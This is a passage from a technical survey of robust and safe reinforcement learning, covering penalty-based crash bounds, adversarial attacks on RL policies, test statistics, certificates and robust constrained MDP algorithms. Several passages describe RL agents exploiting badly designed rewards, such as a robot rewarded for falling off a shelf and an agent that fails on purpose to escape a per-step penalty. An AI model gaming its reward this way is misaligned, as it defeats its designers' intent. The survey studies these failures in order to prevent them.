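For the fast car, with $Y=100$, $v=90$ and $C=100$, the bound is 10%, exactly its worst crash rate. The slow car never crashes, but its bound is 20% because the formula gives the same result whether a return of 80 reflects slow progress or occasional crashes.

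A larger crash penalty $C$ tightens the bound on crash probability. Since driving slowly is always possible, the best robust policy has a worst-case return of at least 80, so its crash probability is at most $20/C$. That is at most 1% for a penalty of 2,000, and at most one in a million for a penalty of 20 million.

The bound also covers disturbances that the adversary never chose. In the traffic and sensor-error example, the car's final worst-case return of 85 guarantees a crash rate of at most 15% under both disturbances. The adversary can ignore the sensor error only while traffic lowers the return more. With a crash penalty of 10,000, a 10% crash rate under the sensor error would lower the return by 1,000 points, so the adversary would choose the sensor error.

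This reply works only if the task can be done safely. If every policy fails in at least 2% of runs under some model, raising $C$ also lowers $v$, and the bound never falls below 2%. The failure probability is also averaged over starting states, so the policy may fail much more often from a rare starting state.

#### How discounting weakens the bound

With a discount factor, a failure after $t$ steps costs only $\gamma^tC$ from the point of view of the start. For failures within the first $H$ steps, the cost is at least $\gamma^HC$, so the bound becomes

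$$\Pr[\text{failure within }H\text{ steps}]\;\le\;\frac{Y-v}{\gamma^{H}C},$$

where $Y$ and $v$ are now discounted returns. Suppose $Y-v$ is 20 and $C$ is 20,000, so that the bound without discounting is 0.1%. At $\gamma=0.99$ it rises to about 0.27% for the first 100 steps and 15% for the first 500. For 1,000 steps the formula gives more than 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

A discount factor closer to 1 tightens the bound. At $\gamma=0.999$, the bound for 1,000 steps is only about 2.7 times the undiscounted one, if $Y-v$ stays the same. But no finite penalty gives a useful bound of this kind for a machine that runs indefinitely, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a sufficiently distant failure to almost nothing.

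### When a finite penalty is enough

In some problems, a finite penalty can rule out failure altogether, not just limit its probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that stays in any unsafe state it enters and loses $C$ at every later step. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H^*$ steps.

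After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ forever. After a safe action, it can earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

$$C\;>\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty per step must exceed about 0.1 if failure follows a bad decision within 10 steps, 1.7 if it takes up to 100, and 151 if it takes up to 500. The penalty has to grow because the agent can collect reward from the bad decision for longer before it fails.

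*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general result for systems without randomness. It starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car speeding towards a wall may be outside this set well before it hits the wall, because it can no longer stop in time. The paper defines a value function as safe if every policy that is optimal for the penalised reward avoids failure from every state in the kernel and achieves the highest return that any safe policy can.

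If failure follows within a bounded time after the system leaves the kernel, some finite penalty provably produces a safe value function. Every larger penalty also works, and none reduces the return of the best safe policy, because that policy never incurs the penalty. The designer can therefore choose a penalty larger than necessary without changing the optimum.

#### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the result with a robot that drives along a shelf. If it goes over the edge, it falls for a time $T_f$ and breaks when it hits the ground. The reward is deliberately badly designed, so that the robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling.

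If the robot takes five units of time to cross the shelf, and each unit of delay reduces a reward to 37% of its value, the penalty for breaking must exceed about 4.4 when the fall takes one unit and about 295 when it takes five. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. If the robot received the penalty as it left the shelf and the run ended there, a penalty of about 1 would be enough.

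The size of the penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the rest of the reward. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it earned 1 only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to an unavoidable failure. A reward that discouraged high speeds and heavy use of the thruster required a penalty of 136, because it gave the satellite less reward in some safe states.

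*ROSARL* (2023) describes a related problem, in which an agent deliberately fails so that it stops receiving a penalty at every step. In one small example, the optimal policy goes directly to the unsafe state when the penalty for entering it is 1, and avoids it only once that penalty exceeds 2. The penalty needed to keep an agent out of unsafe states also depends on the size of the MDP.

#### Where the result stops

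A penalty cannot reliably express a rule that allows some risk. In the first driving example, suppose a regulator allows crashes in 1% of trips. Under the worst model, the best policy within that limit would drive fast on one trip in ten, chosen at random, and earn 82 before penalties. But with a penalty below 200, the optimal policy always drives fast, and above 200 it always drives slowly. At exactly 200, every mixture has the same return, so an algorithm might return any of them, including always driving fast. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties alone are ill-suited to such problems.

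Their proof also excludes random disturbances. They expect it to extend to systems that can stay safe under any disturbance, the case closest to robust RL. If no state allows this, they expect that penalties may make the policy perform worse than necessary. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy, because changing the network's output for unsafe states can also change its output for safe ones.

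### What a large penalty costs

Penalties can work well in practice despite these gaps. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found useful policies that satisfied the constraints. These methods also did better than some algorithms designed for constrained problems. The difficulties grow as the acceptable failure rate falls and the penalty rises.

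One difficulty is that the agent rarely experiences the event it has to avoid. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a plain collision penalty gives a near miss the same score as a safe trip. Suppose a policy crashes once in a million trips and the penalty for a crash is 20 million. The average penalty is 20 per trip, but almost every trip has none. Estimating that average with a standard error of 5 would take about 16 million trips.

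To warn the agent earlier, some rewards in the review include a penalty that grows as the time to a possible collision shrinks. Others scale the collision penalty with speed, damage or whom the car hits. These rewards give the agent more information, but the satellite example suggests caution. Penalising states where the car can still avoid a collision makes those states less attractive, so the penalty for the collision itself may have to be larger.

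A large penalty can also stop the agent from learning the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a car that correctly learns that its current driving is too dangerous, so it stays still and never gets the practice it needs to improve. The paper suggests that the weight on collisions would generally need to increase as the car improves. If a designer increases the weight this way, the bound must use the final penalty and a worst-case return recalculated with that penalty.

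The bound also requires $v$ to be a true lower limit on the worst-case return, but the return measured against a trained adversary may be too high because the adversary can miss the worst disturbance. With a crash penalty of 2,000, a reported worst-case return of 80 seems to guarantee a crash rate of at most 1%. If the true worst-case return is −120, the car could crash in up to 11% of trips.

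## Why the worst case in training may not be the worst case in use

Any of three problems can make a policy look more robust than it is. The designer's uncertainty set may leave out errors that matter, the algorithm that searches the set may miss the worst disturbance, and the tester may run the policy too few times to see a rare failure.

### When the real error is outside the set

Suppose a self-driving car has trained with errors of up to 3 metres in the observed gap. If fog raises the error to 5 metres, the worst-case return from training is no longer a guaranteed minimum. The designer could have allowed for 5 metres, but the policy would have been more cautious. Errors of a different kind are harder to allow for, because raising the limit may not be a practical way to include them.

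For camera images, a budget often limits how far the adversary can change each pixel, for example by 3 levels out of 255. If someone knocks the camera and the image shifts sideways by one pixel, a person would hardly notice, but a pixel at the edge of a white object may turn from black to white, a change of 255 levels. A budget large enough to allow this would allow every possible image, so the policy could learn nothing from its observations.

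In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents on small natural changes of this kind. Impact was measured on a scale where 0 means a change doesn't affect the agent's score and 1 means the score falls to the game's minimum. On BankHeist, an attack computed from an ordinary agent's own network had an impact of 0.98. Rotating the image by 1.4 degrees, which requires no knowledge of the network, had an impact of 0.997.

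The table shows the impact on ordinary agents and on agents trained with two defences against false observations, RADIAL and a version of SA-DQN.

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
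| Shift by 1 or 2 pixels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SA-DQN gave almost complete protection against blur on BankHeist, but otherwise the defences helped little or not at all. Most of the changes were strong enough to ruin every agent, so the table gives little evidence of which agents are more fragile. Korkmaz therefore varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made an adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one.

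Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects broad areas. Training against fine detail may leave a policy more vulnerable to broad changes. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training. That seems too strong given the results for blur, but the brightness test shows that a policy can become more robust to changes within its training budget and less robust to others. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly reports that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

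Physical errors can also differ greatly in their effects. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested their method, GRAD, and two versions of robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), a method for model uncertainty. Changing the stiffness of a walker's foot joint lowered the returns of all three by less than 6%, while changing the range of an actuator in HalfCheetah lowered their returns by 77% to 86%. Good results under one modelling error are therefore weak evidence that a method will do well under another.

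#### Errors that persist over time

An error model can match the size of real errors but not how they vary over time. Suppose a car averages ten distance readings, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 3 metres. The average then has a standard deviation of about 0.95 metres. If instead a misaligned camera adds 3 metres to every reading, the average is also off by 3 metres. A policy trained with fresh random noise at every step may have learned to rely on averaging, which doesn't remove a constant error.

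An adversary with an ordinary budget can produce a persistent error by choosing the same error at every step. But it can also produce physically implausible sequences, such as a strong wind that reverses direction from one step to the next. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier, 2024) makes a similar criticism of rectangular uncertainty sets.

Liang and colleagues address this with a second limit on the adversary. If $p_t$ is the error it adds at step $t$, then

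$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon.$$

They call errors that satisfy both limits temporally coupled. They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. *TCRL* (2026) applies the same idea to agents with a cost limit, using a network that estimates the worst-case safety cost.

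### When the search misses the worst disturbance

Adding the second limit only removes options from the adversary, so it cannot make the true worst case more damaging. Yet it made the trained attacks on some existing robust agents more effective. Agents trained with WocaR-RL kept their balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. When Liang and colleagues (2023) loosened the limit, the attacks did less damage, even though the adversary could still use every attack that the tighter limit allowed.

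The attackers with more freedom must therefore have missed better attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that the second limit makes the search easier because it leaves fewer choices at each step. The agents' scores under ordinary attacks made them look more robust than they were, even against the disturbances in the original set.

GRAD tries to reduce this problem by training against many adversaries:

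1. Keep a collection of agent policies and a collection of adversaries.
2. Work out an equilibrium between the two collections, which gives a probability for each member.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat.

Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest earlier method's. In another test, which limited changes relative to the average error over the past ten steps, its lead ranged from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on a simulated humanoid. Part of GRAD's advantage may come from longer training, since it trained for 10 to 20 million steps and the alternating methods for 2 to 10 million.

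Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD approaches an equilibrium in finite-length tasks with a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof assumes that each new agent and adversary is close to the best possible response, which may not hold when neural networks are used to search for those responses. The experiments also use continuous actions, which the proof does not cover.

#### No single attack is always the strongest

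Liang and colleagues (2022) warn in their earlier paper on WocaR-RL that estimates based on a learned attacker "can be overly optimistic". Their results for the video game Pong, where the highest score is 21, show that the most damaging attack depends on the agent. RADIAL scored 21 under the gradient attack PGD but 13.2 under PA-AD. An ordinary DQN agent did worse under PGD (−21) than under PA-AD (−19).

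A tester should therefore try several attacks on each policy and report the lowest score. Repeating the test with a larger budget can also expose a failed search. The larger budget includes every attack that the smaller one allowed, so if the score rises, the search missed a stronger attack.

#### Newly trained opponents

Two-player games provide a severe test of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues attacked agents trained for simulated robot contests, such as one in which a player wins by staying on its feet after its opponent falls. The agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents against the finished agents, and some of these opponents could beat the agents.

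The new opponents could affect what the agents observed only by moving their own bodies, whose joint positions were part of the agents' observations. They could not tamper with the agents' sensors. Despite long training, the agents were not prepared for opponents that behaved differently from those they had trained against.

Go programs that play far better than any human can lose to simple strategies called cyclic attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were further versions of the cyclic attack, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples but not the general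 strategy.

A trained opponent searches for a policy's weaknesses, while disturbances in ordinary use arise by chance. A robot that loses to such an opponent may therefore rarely meet equally bad conditions. This is a good reason not to treat a successful attack as a forecast of everyday performance. A worst-case claim, however, covers every disturbance in a given set, so one successful attack within that set refutes it.

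### When tests find no failures

Even with the right set and a perfect search, a tester can observe only a limited number of runs. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

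The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

After 50 runs without a failure, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, or one trip in 17. A single failure in 50 runs would raise that upper bound to about 9%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) also treats each run as a success or failure, and gives the tightest possible lower bounds on the success rate at a chosen confidence level.

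Small samples also make it hard to compare policies. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies for a pancake task. One succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts, or 83%, and the other in 11 of 17, or 65%. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

The bound becomes misleading if a developer tests many policies and reports only the best. A policy that fails in 5% of runs has about an 8% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. Among 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is about 80%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) addresses this by requiring the bounds for all the candidates to hold at the same time. For 20 policies, 95% confidence in all the bounds takes about twice as many runs without a failure per policy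 as testing a single policy would.

The runs must also resemble the conditions of use. Fifty trips on the same dry road provide little evidence about wet roads, and fifty runs without a failure against one attacker bound the failure rate only for that attacker. In a simulator, the bound applies to the simulated world, including its modelling errors.

### What certificates guarantee

A certificate is a proof that some property holds for every disturbance within a given radius. Unlike a score measured under known attacks, it also covers attacks that nobody has found. The two main methods are interval bounds and randomised smoothing, and they can certify different properties.

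#### An unchanged action

Interval bounds use the same technique as WocaR-RL to calculate limits on the network's possible outputs. Suppose these limits show that, for every observation within the radius, a car's network assigns braking a value of 8 or more and every other action a value of 7 or less. No allowed error can then change the decision to brake. If the upper limit for another action were 8.5, the method could not certify braking, although the decision might still never change. The radius usually limits the error in each observed number at each step, for example to a few levels of brightness per pixel.

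If every decision in a run has a certificate, the attacker cannot change any of them. But if only 990 of 1,000 decisions have one, the attacker may be able to change one of the other ten. The car could then reach states it never visited in the original run, where its decisions may have no certificates. Liang and colleagues (2022) criticise step-by-step certificates because an action that appears safe now can lead to a very vulnerable state later.

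A certified action may also be dangerous in itself, such as driving into a wall. The certificate only guarantees that the policy will take the same action with imperfect sensors as it would with perfect ones.

#### A minimum return

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the observations before the policy acts. The noise makes a small attack hard to distinguish from chance, so the attack can only slightly change the distribution of outcomes. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this limit to certify the expected total reward over a run of limited length.

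Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and a run without an attack has probability $p$ of earning more than some amount. Let $B$ limit the total size of the attack, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes over the whole run. The probability under attack is then at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For $p=0.99$, the guarantee weakens quickly as the attack grows:

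| $B/\sigma$ | Guaranteed probability under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

Applying the formula to many reward levels gives a lower bound on the average. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead searches for such a bound directly by optimisation.

Since $B$ covers the whole run, the radius per step shrinks as runs get longer. An attack spread evenly over $T$ steps can use only $B/\sqrt{T}$ per step, which for $B=1$ is 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.01 over 10,000. Small changes to images also use up the budget quickly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by one level out of 255 uses about 0.33. More noise allows a larger $B$ but makes the policy's task harder. The certificate applies only to the policy with the noise added.

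*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to certify both individual actions and a minimum total reward. The paper applies this to several existing robust methods on two Atari games, highway driving and balancing a pole on a cart.

#### A limit on failures

A minimum return does not limit how often a car crashes unless crashes reduce the reward enough. Smoothing can limit the crash rate directly, because the formula works for any property of a run. A designer can define $p$ as the probability that a run never enters an unsafe state. If 300 runs with the noise but no attack are all safe, $p$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence. At $B/\sigma=1$, the certified limit on the failure rate under attack is then about 9%.

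Reducing this to 1% would take about 6,800 runs without a failure, or about 400,000 at $B/\sigma=2$. The certificate therefore still depends on testing, and the designer still has to guess the radius and the kind of error. The one-pixel camera shift may be far outside the certified radius.

### How current methods fare across kinds of disturbance

Most papers on robust RL test a method on the kind of error it was designed for. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which testers can disturb the observations, actions, rewards or environment. In its experiments, ordinary PPO's performance on HalfCheetah fell quickly as random noise in the observations or actions increased, especially when training had not included the noise.

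There were also large differences between robust methods. A method called RSC remained more stable than ATLA when an object's position changed together with its colour, or the distance to a door together with the height of its handle. RSC is meant to stop agents from relying on misleading associations like these, while ATLA trains them against false observations. But the disturbances in these tests were also present during training, so the results don't show how well the methods handle new ones.

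In another experiment, a large language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and chose false observations for a four-legged robot. These did more damage than random noise from the same range. A general-purpose model can therefore serve as an additional attacker, though it is not guaranteed to find the worst attack.

Chen and colleagues (2026) ran broader tests in *RobustRLlib*. They trained each method in its usual way, froze the resulting policies and applied the same disturbances to all of them. Two fixed reference returns set the scores of 0 and 100, although a policy can fall outside that range. Averaged over 220 settings, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones at the mildest of four disturbance levels and 5.1 points higher at the strongest, where both groups scored much lower.

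Chen and colleagues write that methods do not reliably do best on the kind of error they target. The match was fairly good among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator. Domain randomisation, which targets errors in the dynamics, did best on those and on delayed execution, while ATLA with smoothing and memory, which targets false observations, did best on those and on altered actions. Among methods that learn from fixed data, the leaders varied more, and most methods improved little on the ordinary algorithms they build on.

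Combined disturbances did more harm than any single one. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method of each type on two tasks, and both scored less than half of what they did undisturbed. Delay particularly hurt the one-legged hopper, which lost about two thirds of its score because it fell when it corrected its movements too late. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, also lets testers combine disturbances, such as false observations with changes in gravity and in the friction between fingertips and keys.

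A larger disturbance does not always have a larger effect. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions. The task was to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur but had almost no effect on performance. Korkmaz found nearly the opposite. Brightness ruined the performance of an adversarially trained agent, while blur had little effect on one of the defended agents.

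Chen and colleagues also measured safety on a task where a robot arm must open a drawer while keeping the strain on its joints within a limit. A policy trained with domain randomisation achieved 99.6% performance but exceeded the limit in every episode. SPiDR, which accounts for this strain during training, performed equally well and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

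## Adding explicit safety requirements to robust training

SPiDR is one example of robust training with an explicit safety requirement. Designers can add such a requirement by limiting the worst-case cost, training an adversary to cause violations, or having a separate controller correct the policy's actions at run time.

### Limiting the worst-case cost

A robust constrained MDP, as explained earlier, has separate worst cases for return and cost. To write it compactly, let

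$$F(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,P),\qquad G(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)-\xi.$$

$F(\pi)$ is the worst-case return of policy $\pi$, and $G(\pi)$ is the amount by which its worst-case expected cost exceeds the limit $\xi$. The problem is to maximise $F(\pi)$ subject to $G(\pi)\le0$. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the resulting policy's expected cost is within the limit.

#### Why Lagrangian methods break down

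In an ordinary constrained MDP, a Lagrangian method replaces the cost limit with a penalty. It maximises $J-\lambda(J_c-\xi)$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. If some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, the right $\lambda$ gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem, a property called strong duality.

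With an uncertainty set, the objective becomes $F-\lambda G$, and its two terms may come from different models. Suppose a car's policy has a return of 60 and no cost in heavy traffic, and a return of 90 and an expected cost of 0.2 when it meets an aggressive driver. With a limit of 0.1 and $\lambda=100$, the objective is $60-100\times(0.2-0.1)=50$, which combines the return in heavy traffic with the cost of meeting the aggressive driver.

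A designer might instead give the combined reward to robust value iteration, which finds a single worst model. The combined score is $60+10=70$ in traffic and $90-10=80$ with the aggressive driver. The adversary therefore chooses traffic, and the calculation misses the violation that occurs with the aggressive driver. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives this mismatch between worst cases as the reason robust value iteration does not work here.

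Strong duality can also fail, as Ma and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose an agent in an ordinary constrained MDP tosses a coin before each run to choose between two policies. Some single memoryless policy has the same expected return and cost as this mixture, and the proof of strong duality relies on that fact. With several models, matching the mixture may require a different policy in each model.

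Ganguly and colleagues describe one remedy, an earlier method that keeps strong duality by choosing at random from a collection of policies. But the limit then only has to hold on average over the collection, so some policies may exceed it.

Even with the right multiplier, training can get stuck. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, give an example with two models. Changing the policy's action improves task performance in one model but raises the safety cost in the other. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although a very different policy would be better.

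They prove that such traps exist for every discount factor. In their construction, the objective is to minimise a task cost plus a safety cost, and the trapped policy's total cost is at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ above the optimum. At $\gamma=0.99$ this gap is about 18.6, while each cost can be at most 100.

#### The epigraph method and its correction

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) avoid adding the two gradients by turning the objective into another constraint. In terms of returns, their method looks for the highest target $z$ for which some policy has a worst-case return of at least $z$ and also satisfies the limit. This is the largest $z$ for which

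$$\min_{\pi}\;\max\{\,z-F(\pi),\;G(\pi)\,\}\;\le\;0.$$

The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, works as follows:

1. Choose a target halfway between the lowest and highest values that remain possible.
2. Train a policy to reduce the larger of its shortfall from the target and its excess cost. Each update follows the gradient of only one of them.
3. If both end up at or below zero, raise the target. Otherwise lower it.
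4. Repeat until the range of possible targets is narrow enough.

Each round halves the range, so ten rounds reduce a range of 100 to about 0.1.

The paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP. According to an erratum, this main result is incorrect. The proof assumed that step 2 could not get stuck at a bad policy, but the two gradients can still conflict even though the algorithm follows only one at a time. If the shortfall and the excess cost are equal, reducing either one may increase the other, and training may then hover around the same policy.

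*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two possible models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first policy makes it worse. If training starts at the first policy and takes small steps, it stays near that policy.

They also prove that no simple repair will work in general, because finding a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard even with an $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty set. Deciding whether any policy satisfies the limits is also NP-hard. This is surprising because dynamic programming solves robust MDPs with such sets, and linear programming solves constrained MDPs with a single known model.

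However, checking whether a finished policy satisfies the limits is much easier than finding one that does. For a small problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, robust dynamic programming can compute the policy's worst-case cost. A designer can therefore train with a method that has no guarantee and then check whether the resulting policy satisfies the limits. Even if it does, a better policy may also satisfy them.

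The original experiments are still evidence that the epigraph method can work. On randomly generated problems with five constraints, EpiRC-PGS quickly found policies that satisfied the constraints at a low task cost. The Lagrangian methods found no such policy in some settings.

#### Newer methods

Ma and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their algorithm, RRPO, adapts CRPO, a method that works directly on the constrained problem. When the uncertainty set is small enough, RRPO's convergence rate matches the best possible rate for ordinary constrained RL. But Ganguly and colleagues argue that a robust version of CRPO may not be guaranteed to finish in a bounded number of steps, even with finitely many states.

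Their own method, RNPG, minimises

$$\max\{\,C(\pi)/\lambda,\;G(\pi)\,\},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the worst-case expected cost of the task itself, such as travel time. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed number that makes the task cost small compared with a violation. If the task costs at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, then $C(\pi)$ is at most 100. With $\lambda=200$, the first term never exceeds 0.5, so any larger violation takes priority. The solution can exceed the safety limit by at most 0.5.

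To rule out violations completely, RNPG tightens the limit by a margin $m$. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it then finds a policy that satisfies the original limit and is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of updates grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon^2m^2)$. The proof has three demanding assumptions:

- The best policy satisfies the limit with at least $m$ to spare. When safety and reward conflict, the best safe policy often uses up the whole limit, as Liu and colleagues showed for ordinary constrained MDPs.
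- No model in the set makes any transition more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as the nominal model does. At $\gamma=0.99$, an event with a nominal probability of 10% can become at most about 10.1% likely. A car designer who is unsure whether 10% or 20% of drivers fail to give way could not use such a set.
- One policy solves the minimisation above from every starting state.

This guarantee is consistent with the hardness result, but a fast method can have such a guarantee only if its assumptions exclude the hard cases. For cases where the best policy has no known margin, Ganguly and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the policy may exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$ and the number of updates grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

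The experiments used $\lambda = 50$ throughout and did not enforce the second assumption or use a known margin. In one task, a river with six islands where the water becomes more dangerous towards one end, RNPG found a policy within the safety limit but EpiRC-PGS did not. On a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions, both methods satisfied the constraint and RNPG earned more reward. RNPG was also about two to six times faster across four tasks, mainly because it does not have to search for a target.

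### Training an adversary on the safety margin

A limit on expected cost still lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. If a requirement must hold at every step, a designer can replace the cost with a safety margin $h(s)$, which is negative exactly when state $s$ violates the requirement. For a car that must stay at least five metres from other vehicles, $h$ could be the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, minus five.

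Li and colleagues define the safety value of a state as the lowest margin that the agent can guarantee from there:

$$V_h(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{t\ge0}\;h(s_t),$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. The value depends on the lowest margin in a run, not the sum. If the margin is 4 metres, then −1, then 6, the sum is 9 but the lowest margin is −1. A later improvement cannot cancel the violation.

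The states with a safety value of at least zero form the robust invariant set. It resembles the viability kernel, but includes only states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the adversary does within its budget.

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s². If the adversary can make the road slippery enough to reduce braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres. It is therefore outside the robust invariant set, although it could still stop in time on a dry road.

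#### How the safety value is learned

The safety value satisfies an equation much like the robust Bellman equation:

$$V_h(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a\min_w V_h(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ and disturbance $w$. Repeating this update may not lead to a unique answer, so Li and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma_h$:

$$V_h(s)=(1-\gamma_h)\,h(s)+\gamma_h\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a\min_w V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

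This makes the update a contraction, but it also makes distant violations look less serious. Suppose the margin is 10 metres now and will inevitably fall to −1 in ten steps and stay there. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the discounted value is about +0.05, so the state appears safe, although the true value is −1. Li and colleagues prove that the error disappears as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, and they assume $\gamma_h$ is close enough to 1. With any fixed discount factor, though, a violation far enough ahead can go unnoticed.

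The method trains a safety policy to maximize the safety value and a task policy to maximize the worst-case return. Inside the robust invariant set, the task policy is restricted to actions that keep the agent in the set. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy, because the adversary can force a violation and the agent can at best limit it.

Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best possible ones when there are finitely many states and actions and the dynamics have no randomness. The estimated invariant set never shrinks during training. The proof requires exact calculations, including finding the worst disturbance for every action.

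The version for larger problems, dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), uses neural networks instead. One adversary network is trained to lower the return and another to lower the safety value. An additional network sets a multiplier for each state. The guarantee does not apply to DRAC because its networks only approximate these calculations.

#### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on the same three tasks on which their RARL agents had been unsafe even without an adversary. They tested each agent without disturbances, with the safety adversary, and with the performance adversary, and plotted return and constraint violation separately.

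Only DRAC and a simpler version of it without the performance adversary stayed safe in all three conditions. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and RAC, a method that learns safety values without an adversary, were safe only when there were no disturbances.

The simpler version of DRAC stayed safe against the performance adversary, which was not used in its training. This supports the idea behind the invariant set, since a policy that can withstand the most dangerous disturbance should also withstand less dangerous ones of the same size. Adding the performance adversary to training considerably increased the return. Without any disturbance, DRAC also had a higher return than the Lagrangian method and RAC, so the extra safety did not lower the return in these tasks.

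The adversaries in the tests came from DRAC's own training, which gave DRAC an advantage over the other methods.

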